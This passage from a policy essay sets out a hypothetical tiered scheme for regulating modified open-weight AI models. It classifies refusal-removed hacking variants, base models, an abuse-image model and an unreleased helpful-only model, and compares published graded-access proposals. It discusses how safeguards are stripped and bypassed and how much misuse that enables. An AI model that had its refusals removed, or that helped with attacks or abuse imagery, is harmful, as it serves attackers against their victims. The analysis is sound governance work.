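A law that stayed within these limits would still need tiers and rules for assigning variants to them. The scheme below is an illustration with hypothetical cut-offs, and no legislature has considered it. Applying it to five variants shows which are easy to place and which a regulator could misplace by making a wrong assumption.

### Three criteria and four tiers

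The regulator would ask three questions about a variant:

1. Does any legitimate purpose need this variant, or would an ordinary model or vetted access to a developer's own model do instead?
2. How much harm does the variant make possible beyond what people can already do?
3. Can anyone still contain the copies?

In practice, the regulator would assess misuse potential first. For each kind of harm, it would multiply the variant's willingness by its capability and subtract the baseline. In hacking, one point would mean one more successful attack per hundred attempts. Suppose the cut-offs are 2 and 8 points. A variant that adds less than 2 points is open to everyone, with no need to justify its use. A variant that adds 2 to 8 points needs a label and a record. Above 8 points, the regulator asks whether any legitimate work requires the variant. If so, verified users can have it; otherwise, the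 law prohibits it.

Who bears the duties depends on whether the variant can be contained. Nobody can recall published weights, as Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), so once a file has spread, the duties should fall on hosts and on services that run the variant for customers.

| Tier | Who may have the variant | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | None |
| Labelled and recorded | Anyone | The uploader names the parent model and states that the variant does not refuse; the host keeps the uploader's contact details and the file's fingerprint |
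| Verified users only | Registered institutions and people they sponsor | The host checks a registration number before releasing the file; holders store it securely if it has not already spread |
| Prohibited apart from named exceptions | Police and authorised testers | Hosts remove it and everyone else deletes it |

The labelled tier lets people use a variant for any lawful reason, which no US drug schedule does. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, propose adding two schedules for nonmedical drug use, one for harm reduction and one for managed sale. They also argue that drug policy involves political questions that no expert discipline can answer. Setting the cut-offs in the tiered scheme involves the same kind of question, because a test can measure how many points a variant adds but can't determine how many are too many. Legislators should therefore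 set the cut-offs and leave the measuring to a technical body.

Penalties would follow a separate scale, as they do in Britain, and would depend on what a person did and knew. Someone who shared a restricted variant by mistake would get a warning and time to remove it, and would be fined only if they ignored the warning. Prison would be for stealing or deliberately leaking a contained model, and for making, sharing or knowingly keeping a prohibited one.

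| Variant | Does a legitimate purpose need it? | Misuse potential | Can anyone contain it? | Access tier | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text model, refusals removed | Not asked | About zero | No | Open | None |
| Near-frontier model strong at hacking, refusals removed | Yes, for some security work | High for people making plain requests | No | Verified users only | Fine |
| Published near-frontier base model | Not asked | Moderate, but hard to measure | No | Labelled and recorded | Small fine |
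| Image model made to depict child abuse | No | High | No | Prohibited apart from named exceptions | Prison |
| Developer's unreleased helpful-only model | Yes, for safety testing | High | Yes | Verified users only | Prison |

### The two refusal-removed text models

The small model belongs in the open tier however readily it complies, because its answers work less often than those people can already get elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing safeguards affects dangerous capabilities more in larger models, which supports leaving small variants unrestricted.

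A regulator is most likely to err here by being too lenient. It might test the model by itself on biology and hacking, and never measure how well the model helps a fraudster or what it can do with a search tool. Testing the model with the software people normally use would catch much of what those tests miss.

GLM-5.3 illustrates the hacking case. Rough estimates based on Fasano and colleagues' figures suggest that a person making plain requests would complete about one attack per hundred attempts with the original model and about 11 with a version whose refusals have been removed. Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model, barely changes the baseline. It readily helps with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but it never reached the most severe outcome in testing. The GLM-5.3 variant therefore adds about 10 percentage points, which puts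 it above the upper cut-off.

Some security teams need such a variant because their clients forbid sending data outside, but the general case for defensive use is weaker than it looks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside the model, which suggests that defenders can make good use of AI that finds flaws. But Z.ai also said that the model's safeguards allow defensive testing while rejecting malicious requests, so an applicant for the variant should have to show what legitimate work the original refused.

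The most likely mistake here is expecting too much from the restriction. Someone who knows a simple bypass already gets about 11 successes per hundred from the original model, so the variant adds little or nothing for that person and, judged on that basis, would be classed as open. We instead classify it assuming that users make plain requests, because restricting the variant would affect hardly anyone else. A version of Kimi K3 with refusals removed would probably be open even under that assumption, since the original already does what people ask.

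### The base model, the image model and the helpful-only model

Requiring verified access to base models would burden every researcher and company that starts from one. With a label, a company building a product would at least know that it has to add its own safeguards.

The regulator is likely to place a strong base model in too low a tier, because much of its danger may appear only after further training. According to Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, the model shares its base model with GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and this ability grew faster than the developer expected. A test of the base model would have missed most of this gain. The regulator should give a base model a standard course of further training before testing it.

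The image model made to depict child abuse is the easiest to place because its only legitimate users are testers and police. The law can ban it even if offenders have other tools. For the other variants, the availability of other tools matters because a restriction burdens legitimate users, and a small reduction in harm may not justify that burden.

Classifying this model by general capability would put it in the wrong tier. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making such material with AI. In 2024, NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* noted that these models had far fewer weights than the 10 billion in the US definition of a powerful dual-use model. The most likely error is to miss a model of this kind because its maker describes it as an ordinary adult model.

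A helpful-only model from a leading developer could score higher than any public variant, but strict storage rules can contain it because only the developer has the weights. The most likely error is that these rules would give the developer an excuse to turn away outside evaluators. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) avoids this by requiring access for auditors in both of its upper tiers. The regulator could do the same and let evaluators work on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there.

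### Expiry and movement between tiers

A variant's tier would change as stronger models became freely available. Suppose the hacking variant keeps its score of 11 while developers publish better models with weak refusals:

| Months after listing | Score of the best free alternative | Points the variant adds | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Verified users only |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | Labelled and recorded |
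| 8 | 12 | 0 | Open |

After eight months the variant is as dangerous as it was at the start, but restricting it no longer helps because an attacker can use a better model. The listing gave defenders time to fix their software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this time is getting shorter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of a closed model released that February.

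A listing for a variant that has already spread should therefore lapse after six months unless the regulator publishes new tests that support it. The regulator should also review it early if a much stronger model appears. Security rules for a model that its developer still contains, such as the helpful-only model, should stay in force until the regulator decides to relax them, with a review every year. If those rules lapsed and someone copied the weights, nobody could undo it, whereas the regulator could restore a lapsed restriction on a public variant with little lost. The ban on the image model would need no expiry date, since it doesn't depend on the baseline.

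Variants can also move to a higher tier. New software for running AI agents might let a small model finish tasks it used to leave incomplete, raising what it adds from 1 point to 4 and moving it into the labelled tier. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. A regulator could apply the same rule to variants and retest a sample from the open tier each year.

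The moving baseline has a serious weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. Suppose five successive releases each add 1.5 points to what was already available. Each is below the cut-off of 2, so all five are open, yet together they add 7.5 points. The regulator should therefore also keep a fixed baseline, such as what people could freely download on the day the law took effect. If the total rose too far, restricting the newest variant would achieve little, because people could still use the previous one. The government would instead have reason to spend more on defences and demand more from developers before their next release.

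### How published proposals set their tiers

The most detailed proposals for graded access concern biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts AI tools trained on biological data into four risk levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts the data into five levels, because a model trained without certain data on viruses is worse at tasks involving viruses.

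| Proposal | What it sorts | Levels | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Butchello | Biological AI tools | 4 | Plausible misuse, new experimental data, novelty of designs, breadth |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | New data on viruses | 5 | What a model could learn from the data |
| Toh and Jain | AI systems of all kinds | 3 | The highest of four ratings |
| Tse and colleagues | Near-frontier open-weight models | 3 | An overall judgment of the model, its likely attackers, where people will use it and how well society can cope |

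None of these schemes depends on a single measured score. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews and a workshop, and ask developers to compare their tools with lists of misuse scenarios and worked examples. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at the lowest level, and a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments on their variants is at the highest. They call this a starting point, and NTI has since said its next step is a clearly defined set of risk tiers. Examples help developers who lack the resources for a full risk assessment, but developers could still interpret them differently, as happened with "potential for abuse" in drug law.

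Toh and Jain's rule is more mechanical. They rate a system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of its field of use, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating sets the tier, so a system rated 1, 3, 1 and 1 goes into tier 3, and low ratings cannot offset a high one. But an abuse-image model could rate low on capability and autonomy, and the high-consequence fields they list, such as defence and aviation, do not include sexual abuse. A scheme that ranks models by general power needs a separate rule for that kind of harm.

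Carter and Butchello also handle one thing better than the illustrative scheme does. They set separate conditions for downloading a model and for using it on someone else's server:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on a monitored server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 | Identified, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
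| 4 | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Monitored use of a variant gets the checks that would apply to downloading a variant one level down, because the operator can watch for unusual requests and withdraw access. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) adds that monitoring is needed to detect gradual misuse, and identity checks to establish who is responsible. A law on hacking variants could make the same distinction, letting a small security firm use a monitored service after a simple identity check but requiring full registration to download the file.

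Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for users elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. This problem would be worse for general-purpose models, because many of their users belong to no institution.

Bloomfield and colleagues pay more attention to how officials would behave. They want guaranteed deadlines for decisions, appeals to a neutral body and rules objective enough that similar cases get similar answers. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing would then do more good. A hacking law could similarly give defenders temporary access to a restricted variant during an attack.

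Their proposal covers only newly created data. They also acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the dangerous skills from data in the lower ones. The restriction to new data is sensible, and it explains why graded access looks more promising in biology than for most model variants. New laboratory data can be controlled from the start, whereas a regulator usually encounters a refusal-removed variant after its parent model is already public. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might in future give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users. Access to those models would then be controlled from the start, when control works best.

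### Duties on the developer before release

A government could put the main duties on the developer of the original model instead. Tse and colleagues' framework shows what those duties might be. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in publishing open weights.

Under the framework, the developer assumes that skilled people will alter the model and measures the most dangerous version they could make. It puts the model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone removes the refusals. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages, gives it only to vetted users or keeps it on its own servers. In the red zone, it suspends release. Models that outperform the best closed ones get the most intensive testing and an outside audit,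 while those far behind them get a simpler evaluation.

Z.ai applied a limited, voluntary version of such a scheme to GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The delay changed only when people got the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

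Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice. Their framework appeared more than two months after the release, so Z.ai had not promised to meet the green-zone test. Read strictly, the test would have required Z.ai to show that the risk from a version without refusals was acceptable, and outsiders made such a version for about $4,400. Developers who test their own models have a reason to pass them, so an independent body should do the testing if the duty becomes law.

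For the hacking model, duties before release work better than restrictions on variants. The developer still holds the only copy at that stage, so these duties can stop determined users as well as casual ones. They also work better for a strong base model, because its developer can publish only the safety-trained release or filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release.

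The image model needs both approaches. Developers can keep abuse material out of their training data, but if an offender adds it later, only a ban on the resulting variant addresses the problem. Duties before release have no effect on the helpful-only model, because its developer never intends to publish it, so it needs security rules instead. The small text model needs none of these measures.

Duties before release also do more harm when they go wrong. If a regulator had blocked GLM-5.3, every programmer who wanted the original would have lost it, including those with no interest in hacking. Restricting variants leaves the original available. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes research into whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Success would ease this conflict, but hacking will probably be among the hardest abilities to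 separate.

A national law would also not reach developers in other countries. NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not restrict weights too, and Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish their models regardless. Restrictions on variants are the only option left for those models and for everything already published.

The two approaches could share a test. A developer that measured the worst version of its model before release would also learn roughly what a refusal-removed variant could do. The regulator could use that result to announce a provisional tier for all such variants on the day the weights came out, before anyone had uploaded one.
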